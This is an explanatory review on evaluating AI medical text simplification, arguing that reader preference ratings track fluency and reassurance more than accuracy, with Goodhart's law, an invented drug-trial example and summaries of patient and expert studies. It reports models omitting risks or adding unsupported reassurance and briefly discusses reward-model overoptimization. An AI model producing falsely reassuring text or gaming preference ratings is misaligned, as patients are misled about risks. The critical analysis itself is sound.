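# When readers prefer the less accurate version: evaluating AI text simplification

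## Text simplification and the limits of reader ratings

Text simplification means rewriting a text to make it easier to read while keeping its meaning. Editors have long done this for patient leaflets and official letters, and large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, now do it too. The original text is called the source.

Simplified text is written for many kinds of readers. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, list non-native speakers, children, people with aphasia or dyslexia, and laypeople reading technical writing. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), which reports on a competition to simplify a shared set of medical abstracts, includes patients and carers who need help with research papers, and clinicians who have to explain those papers to them. Some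 readers find even ordinary plain language too hard. *Prompt-Based Simplification for Plain Language using Spanish Language Models* (2025) distinguishes it from "easy reading", which follows stricter rules because its readers have intellectual disabilities or trouble with reading comprehension. Evaluators therefore have to know who a text is for before they recruit anyone to judge it.

A plain language summary is a shorter account of a technical text, usually a research abstract, for readers without training in the field. Its writer has to select content as well as reword it. Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025), in *An Architectural Advantage of the Instruction-Tuned LLM in Containing the Readability-Accuracy Tension*, distinguish summarising for lay readers from simplification by this added step of distilling the content, which brings a trade-off between brevity and keeping the meaning.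 The PLABA exercise was a simplification task. Its systems adapted an abstract sentence by sentence, so that a reader could trace each plain line back to the expert one. A related exercise, BioLaySumm, asked for one short plain paragraph on a complete article, which means leaving out most of the article.

In practice, simplifying can be hard to distinguish from summarising. When Githinji and colleagues compared versions of biomedical abstracts, the human experts' simplifications were about 9% longer than the sources, while those by Mistral-Small 3 24B and Qwen2.5 32B (both tested in 2025) were 15 to 17% shorter. Shorter wording can carry the same content, but a model that shortens a text it was only asked to simplify may be summarising it.

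### An invented drug trial

Suppose the source is the abstract of a trial with 1,000 people in each group. On the drug, 30 people had a heart attack; on placebo, a dummy treatment, 40 did. The abstract gives this as a risk ratio of 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 1.19. It also reports serious bleeding in 20 people on the drug and 10 on placebo. Two simplified versions are on offer:

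- Version A: "The drug cuts heart attacks by a quarter and is a safe option."
- Version B: "Out of 1,000 people who took the drug, 30 had a heart attack. Out of 1,000 who took a placebo, 40 did. This difference could be due to chance. Serious bleeding happened to 20 people on the drug and 10 on placebo."

The risk ratio is one group's risk divided by the other's, here 3% over 4%, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. If researchers ran the same trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true ratio. This interval runs from 0.47, a cut in risk of roughly half, to 1.19, an increase of about a fifth, and it includes 1. The trial is compatible with all of these possibilities, so it has not shown that the drug prevents heart attacks or that it fails to.

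Version A turns the best single estimate into an established fact. It also gives a relative figure with no baseline: a quarter off a 4% risk is one percentage point, or ten people in a thousand, and ten in a thousand is also the number of extra people who bled seriously. Nothing in the source supports "safe", and the bleeding counts tell against it. (The abstract gives no interval for bleeding. The usual formula puts the ratio at 2.0 with an interval of about 0.94 to 4.25, so a strict checker could ask Version B to mention chance there as well. A possible doubling of serious bleeds is still no ground for reassurance.)

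A reasonable instruction can push a model towards Version A. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) prompted GPT-4o-mini to write like an author of plain language summaries for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The prompt told it to delete confidence intervals, risk ratios and similar statistics in brackets, to keep participant counts and percentages, and to avoid explaining or expanding. In the drug trial, the uncertainty appears only in the bracketed "0.47 to 1.19". Few lay readers can use those numbers, so deleting them is reasonable, but a model that does so without putting the uncertainty into words changes the finding.

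### What an evaluation can measure

Ease of reading is how little effort the wording demands. Evaluators often estimate it with formulas, but the formulas disagree. In the comparison by Githinji and colleagues, Qwen2.5 32B scored 43.8 on Flesch reading ease, which rewards short sentences and short words, while the human experts scored 39.8. The humans did much better on the Dale-Chall formula, which checks words against a fixed list of familiar ones. Their texts scored at a US school grade of 9.4, compared with 12.4 for Qwen's. None of these formulas measures accuracy, so Version A would do well on sentence length regardless of what the drug actually did.

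Comprehension is what a reader can correctly answer or do after reading, so measuring it requires a test. The answer key has to come from the source, because a reader of Version A may understand every word, report that the drug is safe, and be wrong. If the key came from the simplified version, the test would only measure how well readers understood that version.

In a preference rating, a reader chooses between versions of a text or scores how good a version seems. Some studies instead ask readers how accurate the text is. Their answers measure perceived accuracy, which can differ from what a check of the text finds. Replacing the human rater with an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares texts, does not remove the problem, because the judge may respond to the same surface features.

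Accuracy has several parts. The first is faithfulness, which means that the simplified text doesn't contradict the source or attribute to it anything it doesn't say. The second is factual correctness, which means that what the text says is true, whether or not the source says it. If the abstract had misprinted 30 heart attacks as 13, a faithful version would repeat the error and mislead readers. If a version added a true statement about how often similar drugs cause bleeding but presented it as a result of this trial, it would be factually correct about the drugs but unfaithful to the abstract. A checker can judge faithfulness by comparing the two texts, but judging factual correctness takes outside evidence and usually an expert. The third part of accuracy is the absence of serious omissions.

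A good simplification deliberately omits some of the source's content and adds some that the source lacks. Githinji and colleagues note that researchers often treat simplification as a kind of machine translation, but that comparison suggests a standard that doesn't fit, in which the output conveys everything in the source and adds nothing.

The words "a dummy treatment" after "placebo" are not in the drug-trial abstract, but they help the reader. They are an added explanation, meaning a definition, example or piece of background that the source does not contain. A checker who counts every unsupported statement as an error will penalize the most helpful versions, while one who accepts every addition will miss errors like "safe option". Devaraj and colleagues also distinguish insertions that define jargon from insertions that are irrelevant or wrong. In one of their examples, the source said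 that all studies had methodological limitations, and the model wrote that the studies were of poor quality, which sounds like a paraphrase but adds a judgment the source did not make.

Omissions are harder to evaluate, because professionals leave out so much. Devaraj and colleagues had annotators compare sentence pairs from Newsela, a collection of news stories that professional editors had rewritten at several reading levels. At the simplest level, 43% of the rewritten sentences in the test set had lost the main idea of the original, and another 41% had lost something less central. Software had paired the sentences, so some of the missing content may be in the next sentence. Even allowing for that, if every omission counted as an error, most of the professional work in the sample would be judged faulty.

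An omission is serious if it could change a reader's conclusion or decision. A simplified account of the drug trial can leave out the city where it took place, but not the bleeding result. The length of an omission is a poor guide to how serious it is. In one pair that Devaraj and colleagues discuss, a licence lets people add cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence drops those four words, so it also allows cover texts in the unmodified document, which the licence implicitly forbids. Seriousness also depends on the reader. The bleeding result matters to every reader of the drug trial, but more to someone who already takes a blood thinner.

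A reader who sees only Versions A and B can't easily judge any of this. Version A is one short sentence with a clear answer. In Version B, the reader has to compare two pairs of numbers and then learns that the first comparison may mean nothing. An attentive reader can notice that the two versions conflict about harm, but can't tell which is right. A reader who sees only Version A has even less to go on, because nothing in the text shows that a risk is missing. A reader can reasonably answer "A" when asked "Which do you prefer?", but an evaluator would be wrong to report that answer as evidence that Version A is the better account of the trial. Researchers study how often real patients choose this way by comparing patients' choices with experts' checks.

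### Goodhart's law

Evaluators who judge accuracy by preference ratings are using a proxy, a measure that stands in for what they care about. Under Goodhart's law, the usual warning about proxies, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target.

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks started to set targets for the money supply, which they thought they could manage, to control inflation. The money supply can be defined in several ways, and each country tended to pick the definition that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central banking blog, the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, presented a paper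 at a conference in Sydney that July, which the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies as the first reference to the law. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The blog account describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

The more familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000) credits this restatement to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities and built on work by Keith Hoskin. McIntyre also repeats the standard explanation for the monetary case, which is that financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of assets, so when a government restricts one kind of money, business moves to another.

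The original wording makes it clearer than the shorter one that the regularity was real before anyone tried to use it for control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales in one year might well predict births a year or so later, and the correlation would not be spurious. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings.

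A preference rating can fail in two ways. Suppose a hospital shows Versions A and B to 200 patients and most pick A, before anyone has used ratings to choose or train anything. The rating is then merely an imperfect proxy, a bad guide to accuracy from the start. Suppose instead that among leaflets written by careful staff, the ones patients liked best really were more accurate, but a year after the hospital starts to pick its simplification system by patient ratings, the link has gone. Only this second failure is Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because the optimisation caused it. An evaluator can catch the first failure by checking ratings against accuracy once. To catch the second, the evaluator would have to repeat the check on texts produced after the hospital began to optimise, since the rating would have passed the earlier check.

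Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect along these lines, as optimisation that makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. They sort such effects into four variants:

- *Regressional.* Selecting on a proxy also selects for whatever separates it from the goal: a team that writes fifty versions of the drug-trial abstract and keeps the top-rated one has selected partly for charm, so the winner is probably less accurate than its rating suggests.
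- *Extremal.* Pushing the proxy to extreme values leads into territory where the old relationship no longer holds: shorter leaflets may be clearer across the ordinary range of lengths, but a model that keeps cutting arrives at Version A, with no room left for bleeding.
- *Causal.* Acting on the proxy does not move the goal, because the link between them ran through something else: if careful writers produce both short sentences and accurate content, a program that chops up the sentences of a careless text leaves it as inaccurate as before.
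- *Adversarial.* Someone with other goals exploits the proxy: a vendor who learns that hospitals buy on patient ratings tunes its product to sound reassuring.

A problem similar to the causal variant arises in training language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers whose length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. The adversarial variant is closest to the monetary story, and Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a version of it in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*. They model a statistician who fits a prediction rule to honest past data and then publishes it. People adjust their own data to get a better prediction, and they have the strongest incentive to adjust the items that the rule weights most heavily. A hospital that announced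 a heavy weight on "sounds reassuring" could expect vendors to respond in the same way.

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is the disputed one. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that it does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that including it makes the definition very broad. The objection is right if the law is read strictly. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever people select on an imperfect proxy, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that no choice of measure avoids it. Simple mathematics shows how mild the effect can be and when a worse one dominates.

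A reader's rating can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal (here accuracy) and ξ is everything else that affects the rating, such as tone. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats optimisation as keeping only the texts whose rating exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m. Suppose first that G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves, and that G has twice the variance of ξ. For high thresholds, the average accuracy of the remaining texts is then about two thirds of m, with both measured relative to the average text. Raising the threshold therefore still improves average accuracy, but by less than the increase in m. The correlation between rating and accuracy among the remaining texts also shrinks towards zero, so the ratings are almost no help in identifying the most accurate of them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

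It stops being benign when ξ is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the tail of ξ is a power law thicker than that of the goal, then among the top-rated cases a higher rating goes with a *lower* value of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi add an example in which ξ also tends to be large where G is small. In that example, the goal falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. Simplified texts could plausibly behave like this, since leaving out the bleeding makes Version A both less accurate and more appealing.

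Whether they do depends on the shape of the upper tail of reader ratings and on how strongly developers optimize for those ratings when they choose and train models. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring such tails in real applications as future work. A small pilot will not settle the question. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, points out that extremal failures are hard to anticipate because typical outputs do not show them. A pilot with fifty ordinary leaflets samples typical outputs, whereas the version that reaches patients may be the highest-rated of thousands.

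## Studies comparing readers' preferences with experts' checks

Researchers who compare readers' ratings with experts' checks have mostly used outputs that nobody had selected for high ratings. Their results can't test Goodhart's law in the strict sense, but they can show whether ratings are a poor guide to accuracy even without such selection.

A finding that patients preferred the AI version and doctors didn't is easy to misinterpret. The AI version may have been false in places or left out something serious. Or there may have been nothing wrong with it and the doctors wanted a different text for their own work, in which case a hospital might not need to do anything.

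Readers' preferences also depend on the alternative they are given. Most of these studies compared the AI simplification with the original report, which a specialist wrote for other specialists. Lay readers will probably prefer almost any plain rewrite to that report, whether or not the rewrite is accurate. Evaluators can therefore learn little from these preferences about which of two plain texts readers would choose when one is wrong.

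### Doctors and patients want different texts

Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, had 314 patients at two Milan hospitals judge ten pairs of texts. Each pair contained a radiologist's report on a mammogram or ultrasound scan and GPT-4's version of it, made in February 2024 with a one-line request to simplify the report in 50 words. The reports covered every level from 1 (normal) to 5 (strongly suggests cancer) on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade breast findings. The patients did not know who or what had written each text. They preferred the AI version in 63.3% of 2,965 evaluations.

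Twenty physicians, half of them breast radiologists, had already assessed the same ten AI texts. They rated the text "correct" or "highly correct" in 72% of their 200 evaluations, "moderately correct" in 20% and "slightly correct" in 8%. They considered the text potentially misleading in 10.5% of evaluations, but found no major clinical errors, such as a misreported BI-RADS category.

The physicians preferred the radiologist's report for their own use in 74% of evaluations. When judging which version was better for patients, they chose the AI text in 81% of evaluations, compared with the patients' own 63.3% preference for it. The physicians' preference for the radiologist's report therefore mostly reflects what a doctor needs from a report, rather than a disagreement with patients about what suits them.

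The correctness ratings are harder to interpret. More than a quarter were below "correct", but the scale did not separate false statements from missing detail, and a 50-word limit guarantees missing detail. Magni and colleagues also report only totals, so it is unclear how the 21 "misleading" verdicts were spread across the texts. If they were spread evenly, about two physicians in twenty objected to each text, which could be ordinary disagreement. If nearly all concerned one text, patients were rating a text that almost every physician considered misleading, and an evaluator would want to know how many patients chose it. The physicians also knew which text the AI had written, which may have affected their verdicts.

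Patients' preference barely varied with the seriousness of the finding. It was 64.8% for category 1 and 62.4% for category 5, and every other category was within about a point of that range. Earlier research cited by Magni and colleagues had found AI summaries of breast reports accurate in categories 1 and 2 but less dependable in more complex ones. If that was also true here, patients liked the less dependable summaries about as much, but this is a guess without physicians' ratings for each category. The patients were also reading about somebody else. A woman whose own scan suggested cancer might read a 50-word summary more warily, or want a longer one.

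Patients rated simplicity, comprehensibility and empathy, but not accuracy. Of the three, comprehensibility best predicted which version they chose. The odds of preferring the AI text were nearly twice as high when a patient rated its comprehensibility 4 out of 5 rather than 1 (adjusted odds ratio 1.87). Patients aged 20 to 30 chose the AI version in 47% of evaluations (189 of 398), compared with 75% for those aged 40 to 45. A clinic with younger patients could therefore have found the opposite overall preference using the same ten pairs.

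A similar split appears with research summaries. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, to simplify summaries of computational linguistics papers. Readers from other scientific and technical fields found the AI version easier to understand than the original summary in 73 of 92 judgments. Computer scientists then edited 47 of the AI texts and put back much of the terminology. Some of these edits look like professional taste. For example, one editor changed "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon" and "about" back to "approximately".

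Other rewordings changed the content. One source gave a program's score as 86.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of the program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. GPT-4o-mini changed this to "an accuracy of 86.6%", which is a different measure, and added that the program had performed "quite well". Few readers outside the field would notice the change of measure. But Im and Färber collected no accuracy scores, and the readers never saw the edited versions, so we can't tell from their data whether readers favoured the less accurate texts.

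### Shorter versions that leave things out

*Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (Reimann, Haug and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison, because both versions were in plain language. Gemma-3-27B, a 2025 Google model that a hospital can run on its own hardware, simplified 64 German reports from a clinic for older people at risk of falls. Two physicians simplified 32 of these reports each. Sixty-four lay people aged 65 to 91, serving as patient representatives, rated the texts blind, as did two experts, a sports scientist and a geriatrician.

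The patient representatives gave the AI versions an average total score of 17.3 and the physicians' versions 15.0, on a scale from 4 to 20. The sports scientist also scored the AI versions higher (17.9 against 16.8). The geriatrician scored them slightly lower (13.9 against 14.5), but that difference could be due to chance.

The patient representatives' and experts' totals are not comparable, because two of the four questions differed. Both groups rated clarity and language, but the patient representatives also rated how appropriate and how positive the content was, while the experts rated completeness and correctness.

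On the individual questions, both experts rated the physicians' versions more complete. The sports scientist's median scores were 5 for the physicians' versions and 4 for the AI versions, and the geriatrician's were 4 and 3. But the sports scientist rated the AI versions more correct, and the geriatrician's correctness ratings did not differ significantly. The AI versions therefore seem to have left out more information without making more errors.

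How much more the AI versions left out may depend on the instructions. They averaged 1,523 characters and the physicians' versions 2,510, but the model was told to be concise, while the physicians had no length limit. A different prompt might have closed much of the gap, but it might also have weakened patients' preference for the AI versions.

The patient representatives also scored the AI versions higher for positivity. This counted towards the total, so a version could score higher for sounding positive even if the report did not justify it. For someone with a high risk of falling, the less positive text may be the better one. Reimann and colleagues did not check whether the AI versions were more positive than their sources, so the higher scores are not evidence of false reassurance.

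To find out how serious the omissions were, the team re-examined the 48 reports for which at least one expert had rated the AI version less complete. They found three crucial omissions, meaning ones with an immediate and direct effect on treatment: one recommendation for an MRI scan and two referrals to hospital. The AI and human versions had scored about equally on an automatic measure of similarity to their sources, so the scores did not reveal these omissions.

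The count of three crucial omissions is probably too low. Omissions of follow-up examinations and screening were common, but the team did not class them as crucial. Some of these could also be serious, because a patient who never reads about a follow-up examination may not book it. The two judges were also not independent, since one had written half of the physicians' versions and the other was the sports scientist from the rating panel. When the team later tried the newer Gemma 4, the three omissions disappeared. This is encouraging, but the team reran only known failures, so the test couldn't show whether the newer model makes new ones.

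Letters that doctors send after outpatient appointments show a hint of the same tendency. Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, reviewed seven studies of AI systems that wrote or simplified such letters. In one of these, by Shahnam and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o wrote letters about 25 invented cancer cases. Reviewers agreed that the letter contained all relevant information in 80% of assessments of patient letters and 92 to 98% of assessments of clinician letters. Among the consumers, 72% were willing to receive letters like these. They had no doctor's letter to compare them with, so this figure measures acceptance rather than preference.

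### High ratings for inaccurate text

The most direct test of whether lay people rate inaccurate medical text lower used answers to questions, not simplifications. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that people had put to doctors on a health website and had a 2022 version of GPT-3 answer them too. (*NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 under a slightly different title.) Four physicians each judged whether the AI answers were accurate, choosing yes (3 points), maybe (2) or no (1). Answers with a total of 10 or more points counted as high accuracy, and the other 44% counted as low.

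The researchers then picked 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. The abstract, which also appears on the project page for MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, gives the number of participants as 300. That is the total for three experiments. In one, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In another, they rated answers that carried labels, some of them false. The comparison that matters here comes from the remaining experiment, in which 96 people rated ten unlabelled answers each:

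| Average rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants scored the low-accuracy AI answers slightly above the doctors' answers in every row and slightly below the high-accuracy AI answers. None of these differences was statistically significant, though that doesn't prove the ratings were equal. The high-accuracy answers scored only about 0.2 points higher than the low-accuracy ones on a five-point scale, and roughly 300 ratings of each type were not enough to distinguish that difference from chance. A hospital that screened texts with a panel of this size would probably let most of the inaccurate ones through.

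However, some "low-accuracy" answers may contain nothing that any physician called wrong. An answer with three maybes and a yes scores 9, and the instructions reserved "maybe" for information that was debatable or depended on the situation. The three groups of answers also dealt with different questions, which may explain some of the differences in ratings. The doctors' answers were quick posts, some with typing errors, so they were easy to beat on readability. Participants found even the low-accuracy AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' (4.48 against 3.97).

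The physicians who assigned the accuracy labels knew they were rating AI answers. Shekar and colleagues later had physicians rate both AI and doctors' answers. Three who knew the source rated the AI answers much lower for accuracy, while six who did not know it saw no significant difference. Some of the low scores may thus reflect distrust of AI more than errors in the text. The same doubt applies to the breast imaging study, where the physicians also knew which version came from GPT-4.

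*Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* (Horr, Walther and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of a simplification with confirmed errors, carried out in a German radiology department. GPT-4o simplified a fictitious brain scan report that described a meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. In 2025, 50 people read the original and another 50 read the simplified version. The simplified version scored higher for overall impression (4.21 out of 5, compared with 2.05) and on a scale for tone and trust (4.03, compared with 2.83).

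Two radiologists with more than ten years' experience had compared the simplified text with the original and looked specifically for additions and omissions. It still went to readers with three statements that the original did not support:

- The tumour was the cause of the patient's headache.
- The blood supply to the brain was normal. The original said only that the arteries inside the skull looked unremarkable.
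- A thickened sinus lining was a mild chronic inflammation.

The first error could matter a lot, because a patient who believes it may expect an operation on the tumour to cure the headache. Each reader saw only one version, so readers could not spot any of the three errors. No accurate plain version was available, so readers were not choosing errors over accuracy, and an accurate version might have scored just as well. The radiologists' approval is more worrying, because it shows that experts can also approve unfaithful text.

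Comparing an error rate from one set of texts with ratings of another can make the gap between readers' preferences and experts' checks look better established than it is. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* (Anand, Ghersin and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked GPT-4o summaries of 250 scans of anal fistulas, which are abnormal channels near the anus. They found hallucinations (invented or wrong details) in 29 of the summaries, or 12%. Most were wrong positions on the clock face that surgeons use to locate a fistula. Separately, 61 patients rated AI summaries clearer and more useful than the original reports, and just as trustworthy. These ratings don't show that patients trusted summaries with a 12% error rate, because the patients judged only two cases, one simple and one complex, and clinicians reviewed the outputs before patients saw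 them. The study contains no evidence on whether a patient would notice a fistula on the wrong side.

### Preferred texts that passed the check

Readers can also prefer versions that experts find accurate. In a study reviewed by Sheldon and colleagues, Cork and Hopcroft (2025) had GPT-4 simplify 23 real clinic letters from eight hospital departments. All 15 patient representatives preferred the AI versions, and the clinicians who checked these versions found that they kept every key detail and contained nothing invented.

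Results like that are rare in the review, partly because few researchers collected both kinds of evidence. Only two of the seven studies asked patients anything. In one GPT-3.5 study, the share of information that clinicians judged correct ranged from 10% to 90% between letters. In another study, ChatGPT called every complication of cosmetic surgery "rare", including wound infection, which follows 16% of breast reductions. Patients might like such a reassuring error, but none rated those letters. Sheldon and colleagues rate the certainty of all this evidence as very low.

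Some researchers remove inaccurate texts before readers see anything. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 4.0 in late 2024 to generate ten simplifications of each of five medical documents. They checked every simplification against a list of the original's contents, found nothing missing, and chose one per document for the study. Readers rated the chosen versions well above the originals and did better on comprehension questions. Checking first is a sensible way to protect patients, but it means the study could not have detected a preference for inaccurate text, because readers never saw any.

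In these two results, readers strongly preferred simplifications in which the checkers found no errors, so plain language alone seems to be enough for them to prefer a simplification to a technical original. When readers prefer an inaccurate simplification, its errors therefore may not have contributed to that preference.

In the study that used the newest model in this group, the gap was reversed, with experts more satisfied than lay readers. Erdem, Kirilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports*, had GPT-5 simplify 100 reports in February 2026. All three orthopaedic surgeons on the panel gave 91 of the texts at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy and gave 86 at least 4 for completeness. Lay volunteers each read one text. Of these readers, 80% thought the text suitable for patients, but only 56% felt it helped them understand the shoulder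 condition, and 47% said they understood its terms. The study had no second version to compare, so these ratings are not preferences.

However, 20 of the 100 texts received at least one rating of 3 or lower from the surgeons. When the team compared these texts with the original reports, they found that the simplifications had left out or understated findings. One surgeon gave 32 of the 39 low ratings. The team summarised each text by the median of its three ratings, which discounts an objection made by only one rater, and no text had a median below 4. This did no harm if the surgeon was merely too strict, but it discarded the most useful ratings in the study if that surgeon was the only one who noticed errors such as a tear being described as a minor tear.

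### Which kind of gap each study shows

Shekar and colleagues come closest to showing that readers accept wrong text, because only they sorted texts by accuracy and compared readers' ratings of each group. But their participants did not *prefer* the inaccurate AI answers to the accurate ones. They also tested answers from an old model, so applying their results to simplification assumes that people judge both kinds of text in much the same way. Horr and colleagues add only one example of a real simplification that readers rated highly despite its unsupported statements.

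The evidence on incomplete text is better. Reimann and colleagues compared two plain versions of each report, and patients gave higher scores to the versions that both experts found less complete. The missing material was usually minor by the team's definition, but occasionally it was a hospital referral. Magni and colleagues mainly show that doctors and patients want different things from a report, and some doubts about correctness remain unresolved. The comparison of STEM readers with their expert editors also mainly shows that the two groups want different things, but nobody measured accuracy there.

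None of these researchers asked readers to choose between Versions A and B of the drug trial, two plain accounts of the same source, only one of them accurate. We therefore still don't know how often patients would pick the inaccurate one.

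## Why readers reward fluent, confident and reassuring text

A reader will pick Version A of the drug trial if they miss what is wrong with it and something else about it appeals to them. Researchers have studied both conditions, but mostly with chatbot answers, science journalism and medical diagnoses. Some of their results apply to simplified text better than others.

### Errors that readers can't see

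A reader who sees only the simplified text can't tell that something was left out, such as the bleeding in Version A. Showing readers the original abstract does little to fix this, because a patient who could follow it wouldn't need the simplification.

Readers miss many errors even when they have a source they can follow. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers to look for errors in text by five language models, including Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. The models had summarised news articles, written product descriptions from specifications and answered how-to questions. One type of error was inconsistency, meaning that the text misrepresented or changed information in the request. When the models wrote in their default style, crowdworkers reported inconsistency in 5.0% of the texts. The researchers checked a sample themselves and found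 it in 15.2%.

The researchers were testing their own hypothesis and concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers probably missed errors because they worked quickly. They earned 60 pence for each pair of texts, at a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error.

Readers can also look things up, but whether they do seems to depend more on the reader than on the text. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot set up to answer three of them wrongly. Participants could search the web or ask another AI system, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some people checked regardless of the question, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Their existing trust in chatbots explained this difference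 better than anything about the answers. Two panels of readers could therefore rate the same inaccurate text quite differently if one contained more habitual checkers.

### Ease taken for truth

Processing fluency is how easy a mental task, such as reading, feels. In many settings people take ease as a sign of truth and are more confident in judgments that came easily, according to the research reviewed in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021). A simplified text is designed to be easier to read, so readers should be more inclined to believe it and more confident in their judgment of it, whether or not it is accurate.

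In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) had lay people read arguments for medical claims. One version used many technical terms, and the other replaced them with everyday words. The easier version persuaded readers more, and it left them more confident in their own verdicts and less inclined to turn to an expert. The medical question was equally complex in both versions, so the everyday words had not made anyone better qualified to answer it.

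*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a later experiment by Scharrer's group that used published articles word for word. Seventy-three people in Germany imagined that a friend had asked them about a health claim, for example that eating chillies lowers blood pressure, and then read an article about it. Each person read two articles from popular outlets such as the tabloid *Bild* and two digests written for experts. After a press article, readers agreed more with the claim, felt they understood the issue better, and were less likely to say they needed an expert than after a digest. *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, in Times Higher Education, points out that the press articles gave limited information. People therefore seem to have felt more able to judge after learning less. However, the press articles may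 have stated their findings more boldly than the digests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of easier text from the effect of bolder claims.

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* reports an experiment with 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each student read four short texts about its causes. Every text stated its claim in plain words, and only the supporting argument varied between an easy and a technical version. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with the claim averaged 4.40 after easy texts and 3.87 after technical ones, and ratings of the author's credibility averaged 4.33 and 3.49. Students also trusted their own judgment more after easy texts (3.95 against 3.28) and were slightly less inclined to consult an expert (4.28 against 4.63).

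These differences came from the texts that agreed with what the students already believed. When a text gave the sun or the earth's orbit as the cause, easy wording made no significant difference. If patients behave the same way, easy wording will do most to keep them from questioning errors they already believe, such as that any drug a doctor prescribes must be safe.

About a third of the students who justified their verdict on a difficult text mentioned how hard it was to understand, but few mentioned ease after reading an easy one. Readers seem to notice difficulty much more than ease, so an evaluator who asks people why they liked a plain text may not learn that they liked it because it was easy to understand.

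Warnings help only a little. In earlier experiments by the same group, telling readers that a claim was controversial or that the topic was complex reduced the effect but did not remove it. In an experiment at the University of Cologne, viewers found easier video summaries of research more credible, and felt better able to evaluate the studies, even when the researchers had told them about the effect beforehand.

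The largest experiment here partly contradicts the findings above. In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023) had 1,467 lay readers each read four short summaries. Easier text did not make the summary or its author seem more trustworthy, but a more scientific style did. All the texts were meant for lay readers, so perhaps even the difficult ones were not very difficult. Still, on trustworthiness, a preregistered null result from 1,467 people should count for more than a positive result from 43 students. Scharrer's experiments also found that ease makes readers overrate their own judgment, but Jonas and colleagues did not set out to measure this, so their study leaves that question open.

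Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, had GPT-4 write short lay statements from abstracts in the journal *PNAS*. 274 people read a mix of these and the lay statements that the papers' own authors had written. They judged the scientists behind the GPT-4 versions more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent. Some of the appeal of simple text is deserved, because in a further experiment people did better on a comprehension question and summarised the research in more detail after reading the GPT-4 versions.

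Two of Markowitz's choices made it easier to find an effect of style. For the credibility experiment, Markowitz used the five pairs that differed most in their use of common words and told participants to judge the summaries by how they were written. The GPT-4 prompt also followed the journal's advice to its authors to avoid numbers and measurements unless necessary, and leaving these out can turn an uncertain result into a plain statement. Markowitz checked whether the two sets of texts differed in content by counting types of words and recurring themes, but this method can't detect a statement that claims more than its abstract does.

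### Confidence taken for accuracy

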